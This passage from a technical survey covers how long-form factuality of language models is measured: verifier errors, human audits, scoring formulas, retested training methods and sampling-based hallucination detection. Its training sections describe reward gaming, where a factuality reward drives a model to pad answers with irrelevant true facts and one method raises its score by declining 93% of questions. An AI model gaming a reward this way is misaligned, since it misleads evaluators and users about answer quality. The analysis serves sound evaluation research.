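*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so using a stronger verifier may not make its errors more independent of those made by the model that wrote the text.

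Adding more models to a panel helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the votes of nine model judges contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement also fail when models share errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes, consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect.

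Verifiers can also disagree widely. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes users' comments. MiniCheck, a specialized checker, flagged 28.8% of claims as unsupported, and a general language model flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% of claims were flagged by both. Both found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance, so the ranking of topics may be more reliable than either percentage.

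Verifiers make mistakes even when they are given the right document. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark supplies a document with each claim, so it doesn't test search. *GauntletScore* (2026) presents a verifier that scored 79.5 on this benchmark in November 2026, about level with the best published system. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, so this score corresponds to a J of about 0.59.

Narrower tasks give better results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could tell which numbers in papers written by AI agents were traceable to the underlying results. The model accepted 97% of the traceable numbers, and 89% of those it accepted were traceable. Of the 52 numbers that a rule-based program also accepted, 51 were traceable. A program that matches numbers to records makes different mistakes from a language model, so its agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from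 another similar model.

### Evidence that isn't independent

A web search can return copies of the text being checked or of the source it was based on. If someone posted the invented biography of Varga online, a search for the Kessler Medal could return that page, which would appear to support the claim. Several pages that repeat one mistake can also look like independent sources.

The smartphone claim is a milder example of this. Eight of the ten passages that FaStfact retrieved came from one statistics page. That page gives 43 billion as the number of smartphones shipped in 2023, about thirty times the number in its own table. *GauntletScore* counts evidence with a shared origin only once, so it would have counted those eight passages as one.

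Saeed and Razniewski limited circular evidence by searching only for the subject's name, so the wording of an article could not influence the results. They also restricted their web search to a fixed list of 133 domains and excluded copies of Wikipedia. But searching only for the name can miss evidence for specific details, which leaves more claims unverifiable.

Changing the evidence doesn't always change the verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), prompts biased for or against a claim changed about half of the documents retrieved, but shifted the verdicts by at most 4%. The paper takes this as a sign that verification is robust. But the model, Llama 3.1, may have been relying on its memory, since it could reach a conclusion on about half the claims without any evidence.

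Memory is a particular problem when researchers test verifiers on published fact-checks, because the model may have seen them in training. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) measures this recall by asking a model to write a fact-checking article from memory and comparing its evidence with the evidence in the human-written article. Retrieved fact-checks can also contain the answer, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) removes every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict before giving an article to the verifier. Without these precautions, a verifier that does well on old claims can still do poorly on new ones.

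### Auditing a verifier with human labels

To measure a verifier's error rates, people have to label a sample of claims without seeing its verdicts. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers saw each claim in context, together with the search results, and could answer "cannot tell from evidence". They weren't allowed to use their own knowledge or run new searches. They agreed on only 78% of the claims, and both judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. Disagreements have to be settled by a third person or through discussion before the labels can serve as a standard.

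When people check a verifier's verdicts using only the evidence it retrieved, they test how well it interprets that evidence, but they can't tell whether its search missed the right page. When they can search freely, as in the BAFE study, they test the search and the interpretation together. Checking the same claims both ways shows which part causes the errors.

An audit should include plenty of rejected claims, which are often a minority, but the evaluator then has to weight the results. Suppose people check 200 of the 800 accepted claims in the earlier example and all 200 rejected ones, and find that 195 of the accepted claims and 87 of the rejected ones are true. Without weighting, sensitivity appears to be 195 out of 282, or 69%. But each accepted claim in the sample stands for four, so the correct calculation is 780 out of 867, or 90%. Weighting also changes specificity from 96% to 85%.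 Correcting the share of true claims with the unweighted figures would give 117%, which is impossible.

The corrected score also needs a margin of error that covers the human sample. Lee and colleagues give this approximation, in which *n* is the number of claims the verifier scored, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of true and false claims in the human sample:

> standard error ≈ √[observed × (1 − observed) ÷ *n* + *p*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ *m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ *m*₀] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

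With 1,000 scored claims and a human sample of 100 true and 100 false ones, their method, adjusted for small samples, gives a range of about 80% to 96% around the 87% estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of sensitivity, so their rule for dividing the labels would use about 153 true claims and 47 false ones. This would narrow the margin of error from eight points to about seven.

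People could instead use the same 200 labels on random claims from the texts and ignore the verifier. In this example, that would be more precise.

| Use of 200 human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge 200 random claims, without a verifier | ±4.7 points |
| Measure the verifier's error rates and correct its score | ±8 points |
| Judge 200 random claims and adjust the result with the verifier | ±3.8 points |

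The last method, PPI++, starts with the share of the 200 claims that people judged true. It then adjusts that share for how much the verifier's acceptance rate on all the claims differs from its rate on those 200. Fiedler found that PPI++ performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the verifier was weak. But PPI++ needs human labels from the texts being scored, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels as long as the verifier's error rates stay the same.

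Lee and colleagues also tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two answers. Direct human evaluation was more precise than the corrected scores of all seven. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini's corrected scores were more precise than direct human evaluation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) concludes that a highly accurate verifier isn't necessarily useful for reducing human work, because the cost of running it and the uncertainty about its error rates also matter.

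All these margins are calculated as if claims were independent, so they are too narrow for claims that come from a few long texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to study reviews of 82 scientific papers, and accounted for the dependence between claims by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result. An evaluator of biographies can do the same with whole biographies.

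A few hundred careful human judgments may be enough for a single estimate of one model's precision. A verifier is more useful when an evaluator has thousands of texts to score or wants to know which claims in a text to check first.

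## Combining the verdicts into a score

Once each claim has a verdict, the evaluator combines the verdicts into a score. The choice of formula matters because two reasonable formulas can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Song and colleagues use these formulas:

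> precision = S ÷ T
>
> recall at K = min(1, S ÷ K)
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where K is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall.

Suppose two models write about Ilse Varga. One gives a cautious answer with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and the other gives a detailed answer with 50 claims, 36 of them supported. Precision is 90% for the cautious answer and 72% for the detailed one, whatever the value of K.

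| K | Cautious answer: recall | Cautious answer: F1@K | Detailed answer: recall | Detailed answer: F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.95 | 100% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 45% | 0.60 | 100% | 0.84 |
| 40 | 23% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.80 |

The cautious answer ranks first up to K = 11, and the detailed one ranks first from K = 12.

For an answer with fewer than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K). Adding a claim then raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At K = 20, the cautious answer scores 0.60, so adding any guess with more than a 30% chance of being supported would raise its score on average. A high K therefore rewards guessing. Once an answer has K supported claims, further claims help only if they are about as reliable as the rest.

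*Only Say What You Know* (2026) also reports VeriScore results but sets K at the median number of *supported* claims in the models' answers. Song and colleagues use the median number of all claims, which is higher, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. In both papers, K depends on which other models are tested.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues object to using one K for every question. At K = 20, a complete answer to a question that needs only five facts gets 25% recall, while an answer that gives 20 of the 100 facts another question needs gets 100%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) call K "semi-arbitrary" in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and report S instead. S is easier to interpret, but readers must decide how many lost facts a gain in precision is worth.

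### Other scores for other decisions

The error-free rate is the share of answers in which every claim is supported. Errors per thousand words is the number of unsupported claims divided by the length of the text in thousands of words. The table shows all four scores for the two answers about Varga, assuming they are 100 and 500 words long.

| Score | Cautious answer | Detailed answer | Decision it suits |
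|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 72% | whether to rely on a single detail |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.84 | which model to use when coverage matters too |
| Error-free | no | no | whether to publish answers unchecked |
| Errors per 1,000 words | 10 | 28 | how much time to set aside for corrections |

The error-free rate is very sensitive to mistakes by the verifier. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, each independently, it will report an error in 92% of flawless fifty-claim answers. Errors per thousand words has a different weakness, because text without checkable claims lowers it. Adding 500 words of general advice to the detailed answer would halve its rate to 14 without correcting anything.

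### Comparing an answer with a list of facts

Liu, Zhang and colleagues show how much a fully precise answer can leave out. In their example, Llama 3.1 70B was asked why English isn't the official language of the United States even though official documents are in English. It replied that English is the most widely spoken language but has no official status at the federal level, and gave no reason. The answer had a precision of 100% but contained only 34% of the facts on a list of what a full answer could include.

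FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions released with VeriFact, provides a list of reference facts for each question, so recall can be computed without K. For 649 questions from real chatbot conversations, the researchers had four models write answers and pooled the claims that a web search supported. The other 447 questions come from Reddit forums on subjects such as science and history, and their reference facts come from highly rated answers by people. The researchers removed questions that have many equally good answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

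GPT-4o had the highest recall of the twelve models tested, 52%, and a precision of 83%. But it had also written some of the answers used to make the reference lists. On the chatbot questions, its recall was 77%, ten points above that of the largest Mistral model, which had not contributed answers. On the Reddit questions, both models had a recall of about 17%. GPT-4o's lead may therefore come from its contribution to the lists.

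A recall of 17% is better than it sounds, because each Reddit list pools answers from an average of 2.8 people. If those answers were equally long and didn't overlap, each person's answer would contain only about 35% of the list.

### Giving important facts more weight

A biography that leaves out Varga's profession is worse than one that leaves out her textbook, but ordinary recall treats the two omissions alike. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, extract reference facts from retrieved documents and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With equal weights, the formulas are:

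> importance of a fact = (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + (salience − 1) ÷ 4
>
> weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all the facts

Suppose the list has three facts about Varga. The Karas Bridge is rated 5 and 5, which gives it an importance of 2. Her year of birth is rated 4 and 3, for an importance of 1.25, and her textbook is rated 3 and 2, for an importance of 0.75. An answer that mentions only the bridge has an ordinary recall of 33% but a weighted recall of 50%.

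Jafari and colleagues found that the six models they tested were better at including the few most important facts than at covering the full list. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but their unweighted results support this for only two of the three sets of prompts. On the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 42.6% recall and 38.6% precision.

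The method can build a list for any question without human work, but the quality of the list depends on the search. If the search returns pages about the bridge and none about Varga's later career, a full biography will get no credit for covering that career.

### GAMUT's rubrics

A list of required facts can't describe some good answers. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. A user might photograph a dish and ask what is in it and how to prepare it. For each question, a model drafted a rubric describing what a complete answer should contain, and people revised it.

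The rubric records how the facts in an answer relate to each other. A recipe must include its main ingredients and give its steps in the right order. An answer about which dishes use an ingredient must give enough examples, but no particular one is required. If the rubric lists seven dishes, naming any two meets the main requirement, and each dish named also earns a smaller credit. Fixed rules convert the rubric into about 15 checks, which a model then grades.

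Each check belongs to one of three tiers: critical, valuable or background. The score for a tier is:

> tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

An answer that meets four of five checks and omits the fifth scores 0.80. If it contradicts the fifth instead, it scores (4 − 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.33, so getting a fact wrong lowers the score much more than leaving it out. The overall score gives the three tiers weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

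Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. It omitted the content of 29% of the checks and contradicted only 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest, 2.6%, but omitted 39% and scored 53.1%. Part of the difficulty was recognizing the object in the photograph. When the researchers removed the photograph and named the object in the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%, which is a better guide to text-only use.

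Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the rubrics and was the main judge. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the 14 models in the same order when it judged them, so biased grading is unlikely to explain the result. The rubrics could still favor the kind of content Gemini tends to include, even though humans revised them.

GAMUT doesn't replace measuring precision, because it checks only what is in the rubric. An answer that meets every check would get full marks even if it added five invented details, as long as none of those details contradicted the checks.

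### Five training methods, retested

Developers also use these scores to train models. If a score is easy to raise without improving the answers, it can make a training method look successful. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods for making models more factual. FLAME and FactAlign train a model on answers already labeled as better or worse. KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and a formula scores them. FactGRPO is the study's name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

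The researchers did not fully reproduce any of the published results. They reproduced FLAME's gain in factual precision, but did not confirm its claim that the model stays equally helpful. FactAlign's published model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it was trained from, but when the researchers trained a smaller model without part of the original data, the score fell by 2.6 points.

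How a score treats abstention can change the result, as KnowRL shows. Its score excludes questions the model declines to answer. On 500 short questions, this score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, a gain close to the published one. But the share of questions declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results on the same tests. The table gives the scores for 490 biographies. The filter in the last two columns removes credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the request.

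| Model | Supported claims per answer | Precision | Precision with filter | F1@20 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 of 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 of 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 of 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 of 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 of 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 of 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

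No method clearly beat the untrained model. FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies average three words, a result of training on short answers. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 on the filtered F1@20 is statistically significant, but it would not be if K were 23.

This is weak evidence against the methods when they are fully trained. Amatya and colleagues used one small model, trained it once per method and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of its original steps. Longer training might have recovered more of the average 23.1-point gain in precision that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported over six test sets.

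### Scoring choices that outweigh the training

The study is more convincing about measurement. Several choices in scoring the answers changed the results more than most of the training methods did.

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove credit for irrelevant claims | precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on other requests |
| Check against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | precision on biographies falls by about 20 points |
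| Set K from a different group of models | F1@K changes by more than 0.1 |
| Exclude answers without claims | FAITH's precision on other requests rises from 10% to 78% |

The first two rows leave out FAITH, which makes almost no claims. When the claims were checked against Wikipedia instead of web search results, FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

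K varied from 5 to 29 for biographies. The lowest value came from a group of twelve models that included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median. The same answers from the untrained model had an F1@K of 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The ranking of the methods didn't change, probably because all except FAITH make a similar number of claims.

Even repeating the evaluation without changing anything gave different results. Extracting claims twice from the same answers produced identical lists for fewer than half of the answers. A difference of a point or two between models' scores could come from this variation alone.

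The score also depends on how the evaluator averages. The untrained model's 35.1% is the average precision across its biographies, counting any biography with no claims as zero. Dividing all its supported claims by all its claims gives 43%.

The precision figures are probably too low, because the human audit in the previous section confirmed only 65% of the verifier's rejections, compared with 97% of its acceptances. Similarly, the relevance filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it marked irrelevant. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper limits, and the true drops may be little more than half as large.

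### How a model learns to add filler

In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It correctly replied that Wildes was an immigration lawyer, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Almost none of the claims in the response were about Wildes, though nearly all were true.

The main part of their reward formula, S ÷ (T + 1), shows why training can produce such answers. The table compares three answers the model could write if it knew two facts about Wildes.

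| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two known facts | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The two facts and 18 guesses, 6 of them right | 8 | 20 | 0.38 |
| The two facts and 30 true facts about immigration law | 32 | 32 | 0.97 |

Reinforcement learning samples several answers to each question and makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If some answers turn to general facts about the law, they score best, and over many questions the model learns to give general facts whenever it has little information about the subject.

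Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested several versions of the reward. A GPT-4o judge then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

| Reward for | Precision | Supported claims | Judge prefers the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

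The model with the best precision and the most supported claims wrote the answers that the judge rated lowest. F1@K wouldn't reveal this problem, because both of its components reward such a model. The researchers examined the answers and found that general statements barely relevant to the question had inflated the scores.

To fix this, they added a bonus of 0.1 for answers that a judge prefers to a reference answer. This restored the judge's preference, but the bonus is small. In the Wildes example, it would raise the two-fact answer to at most 0.77, still well below 0.97. Amatya and colleagues found that even with the bonus, the reward kept rising with the number of irrelevant claims. However, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, the lowest share among the methods that write long answers. So although the reward favored filler, that short training run doesn't seem to have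 added filler.

A filter for trivial and repeated claims, like the one Jiang and colleagues designed, may not remove this kind of filler. A fact about immigration law can be specific and new but have nothing to do with Wildes, so the filter also needs to check for relevance.

Evaluators can test a scoring system for such weaknesses before they use it. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) adds phrases with no factual content to summaries, such as "The summary entails information in the document", and compares the scores before and after. These phrases don't change the facts in the summary, so any rise in the score comes from a fault in the scoring system.

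### What to report with a score

Published figures for the precision of Llama 3.1 8B's biographies include 8.0% (Jafari and colleagues), 25.9% (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues) and 35.1% (Amatya and colleagues). These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the methods used. The lowest comes from checking claims only against passages retrieved from Wikipedia, while the other two come from checking them against web search results.

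A report should give the average number of claims and supported claims per answer, because precision and F1@K can both be calculated approximately from these. It should also state:

- what evidence the verifier consulted and when, and how often the verifier was wrong in a human audit
- which program extracted the claims, and how much the score changes when it runs again
- whether irrelevant and repeated claims earn credit
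- how many requests the model declined, and how the score treats refusals and answers without claims
- whether the average is over claims or over answers
- the value of K and how the evaluator chose it, preferably with results for a lower and a higher value

To compare models, the evaluator should score all the answers in the same way and with the same K. This means running older models again instead of using their published scores.

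## Detecting fabrication by sampling the model repeatedly

Checking claims against outside evidence works poorly when little can be found, as with obscure people. The evaluator can instead ask the model for the same thing several times and see which details change.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why repeated sampling can reveal fabrication. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" has a very high probability, so nearly every sample contains it. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the samples may differ. A model's answers therefore tend to vary more when it is making up a fact than when it has learned one. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday, described in the first section, fit this pattern.

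### Comparing an answer with other answers

Manakul and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. They then sampled 20 more passages for each prompt, with more randomness, and used a second model to check whether each sample supported each sentence of the original passage.

> inconsistency score = ("no" answers + ½ × unclear answers) ÷ number of samples

If three of 20 new biographies of Ilse Varga supported the claim that her bridge won the Kessler Medal and the other 17 did not, the claim would score 17/20, or 0.85.

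Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table shows average precision, which is high when the sentences a method ranks as most suspect are wrong, or when those it ranks as most reliable are accurate.

| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| 20 samples, compared by a small entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
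| 20 samples, compared by ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| Opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article, compared by ChatGPT | 93.6 | 73.1 |

An entailment model judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. It did almost as well as ChatGPT here and costs much less to run.

Random guessing already scores 73.0 on this test, so the score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. In a harder test, the methods had to find wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Sampling scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing and 65.3 for using the Wikipedia paragraph as evidence, so outside evidence is still better when it is available. For ranking whole passages, four samples worked nearly as well as 20. The correlation with human scores was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

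Spataru and colleagues, who also used consistency scores to stop texts early, tested these scores on 4,516 sentences from biographies written by Llama 2 70B. The best inconsistency score correlated at −0.41 with factual accuracy, while token probabilities barely correlated with it. They also had the model write several versions of each sentence and kept the one that best matched the other samples. This raised factual precision from 44.6% to 53.3%, and the texts lost only about a tenth of their claims.

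### Semantic entropy

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The simplest version of the measure uses only the share *p* of the answers in each group:

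> semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*, summed over the groups

Suppose we ask a model "When was Ilse Varga born?" ten times, and it answers 1921 seven times, 1912 twice and 1919 once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. It would be zero (−1 × ln 1) if all ten answers were the same, and about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, if they were all different.

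The entropy does not show which answer is right, and in this example the most common one is wrong. An entropy of zero also does not show that the model would never answer differently. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, three samples will all contain that answer 73% of the time, and ten samples 35% of the time.

Paragraphs are harder, because a model that rewrites a biography may describe the person's family one time and profession the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions:

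1. A model splits the paragraph into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving the answer away.
3. The original model sees the text that came before the claim and answers each question three times, in a few words.
4. A program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes the entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

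With four items per question, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.56 if one differs and 1.39 if all differ. Showing the model the earlier text keeps the questions clear, but the model may then give the same fabricated answer each time if that answer follows from an earlier mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The texts contained 150 claims, of which the researchers judged 45 false. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better than asking GPT-4 after showing it the newly sampled answers, although that approach did slightly better once each method's most suspect 20% of claims were discarded. With only 45 false claims, this small difference could easily be due to chance.

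The evidence from short questions is broader, covering 30 combinations of models and tasks. Across these, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

### True claims that look invented

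Methods that compare a claim with whole answers can count an omission as a disagreement. If only six of 20 new biographies mention that the Karas Bridge opened in 1958, that true claim gets an inconsistency score of 0.70, even if no biography gives another date.

Asking questions avoids this problem, but the questions can be badly targeted, which Farquhar and colleagues report was the main source of errors in their procedure. The program that groups the answers can also make mistakes. When the researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, two sampled answers said 1 October 1998 and one said 1998. The program put the full date and the year in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable error.

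Sometimes the model's answers vary even though it has learned the fact. *HACK* (2025), a study of certainty and knowledge in language models, found many correct but low-certainty answers to questions about facts the model had learned.

### False claims that look certain

The opposite mistake, missing a false claim, is more serious. A model that learned Varga's birthplace from the mistaken encyclopedia entry could answer "Szeged" ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares a model's answers with its other possible answers, not with the facts. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

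Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these mistakes are, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's main answer. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on short questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Sampling would therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. *HACK* looked only at questions the model knew the answer to but got wrong, and found that 9% to 43% of these wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

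Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error. The table shows the detectors' AUROC scores, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Internal-state detector | 0.89 | 0.75 |
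| Internal-state detector with a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on the self-consistent errors, because the researchers selected them for having no variation. Every other detector also did worse on them, which is more informative.

An internal-state detector is a small program trained on labeled examples to predict errors from the numbers a model computes while processing an answer. The detectors in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Farquhar and colleagues had found a simpler detector of this kind less accurate than semantic entropy (0.69 against 0.79), so the design seems to matter. These detectors require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Both studies used short answers, so the ranking could differ for claims in long texts.

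The last row adds a detector that reads the internal states of a second model as it processes the same answer. This helps because models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Models' errors overlapped more in the multiple-choice tests described earlier, perhaps because those tests offer only a few wrong answers.

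Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it does not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in 30 different wordings, with several instructions and levels of randomness. Some wrong answers became correct under at least one condition, and others never did. Among those that did, the typical question got a correct answer in only 13% to 17% of the wordings, so a majority vote would have returned a wrong answer or no clear winner. Kim and colleagues call the errors that never change "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change arbitrarily.

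Kim and colleagues also re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore score well by finding answers such as "I'm not sure", which already warn the reader. For errors that persisted through every rewording, the model's internal states were more informative than the wording of its answers.

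### Methods for long texts compared

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares four ways to score the claims in a long answer:

- check whether each newly sampled answer, taken whole, implies the claim
- split the new answers into claims too, and compare the claim with its closest match in each
- turn the claim into questions and compare the answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do
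- draw a network that links every distinct claim to the answers that imply it, and measure how central each claim is

The first method, the simplest, did as well as the others or better. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

This is surprising, because the simple method penalizes true claims that other answers omit. Badly targeted questions may do as much harm as omissions. Omissions may carry some information, since a model may be more likely to leave out details it is unsure of. The simple method also needs much less computation. For a text with fifty claims, the settings of Farquhar and colleagues require 100 prompts to write the questions and 900 to answer them. The simple method needs perhaps five or ten new answers, which a small entailment model can compare with the claims.

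Most tests of these methods use subjects that Wikipedia covers. *IUQ* (2026) presents another question-based method and tests it on biographies and on 50 of the 2,280 LongFact prompts, chosen because their subjects have Wikipedia entries. The results may not hold for less familiar subjects, where readers would most need such a method.

The comparison study also found that rebuilding an answer from only its high-scoring claims made it considerably more factual. This requires choosing a minimum score for keeping a claim.

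### Setting a cutoff with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labeled examples to limit how often a system is wrong. The user first picks α, the share of answers that may contain an error. The procedure then has five steps:

1. The model answers *n* prompts. A program splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, such as the number of five new answers that contain it.
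2. People label every claim as supported or not.
3. For each answer, a program finds its safe cutoff, the lowest score at which all remaining claims are supported and stay so at any higher cutoff.
4. The program sorts the *n* safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For each new prompt, the program drops every claim that scores below this cutoff, and a model joins the rest into a text.

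Suppose all five new biographies of Varga give her nationality, profession, birthplace and bridge, four give her university, three give 1921 as her birth year, and no other claim appears in more than two. If people label the claims by checking them against the encyclopedia, the safe cutoff is 4, which leaves five supported claims. If they check her birthplace against the birth register instead, "born in Szeged" is wrong but has the top score of 5, so the only safe choice is to drop every claim. The guarantee still holds when the labeled answers contain consistent falsehoods, but enough of them raise the cutoff for every new answer, which removes true claims along with false ones.

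The guarantee, which assumes no ties between the safe cutoffs, is:

> 1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is supported) ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The proof relies on ranking the new prompt's safe cutoff among those of the *n* labeled prompts. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the labeled ones, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions. With 19 labeled prompts and a target of 80%, the procedure takes the 16th lowest cutoff. The new prompt's safe cutoff has a 16 in 20 chance, or 80%, of being at or below it.

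The 80% is the share of answers with no unsupported claims, not the share of claims that are supported. It is also an average over similar prompts. If half the prompts are about famous people and half about obscure ones, 95% of the answers about famous people could be free of errors, but only 65% of the answers about obscure people. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of labeled prompts, so one small set may give a cutoff that is too low. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 prompts into halves for calibration and testing, the share of answers without errors had a standard deviation of about nine points, though part of that variation came from having only 25 test answers. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.

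### How much text survives

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a random one, but filtering with a poor score removes more true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto filtered the claims in GPT-4's answers by how often each one recurred in five new samples.

| Task | Answers without an error, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | about half |
| Questions from Google users | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
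| Math problems | 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

Many of the claims removed from the biographies were probably true. In the GPT-4 biographies that Farquhar and colleagues tested, 30% of claims were false. If the rate was similar here, at least two-fifths of the removed claims were true.

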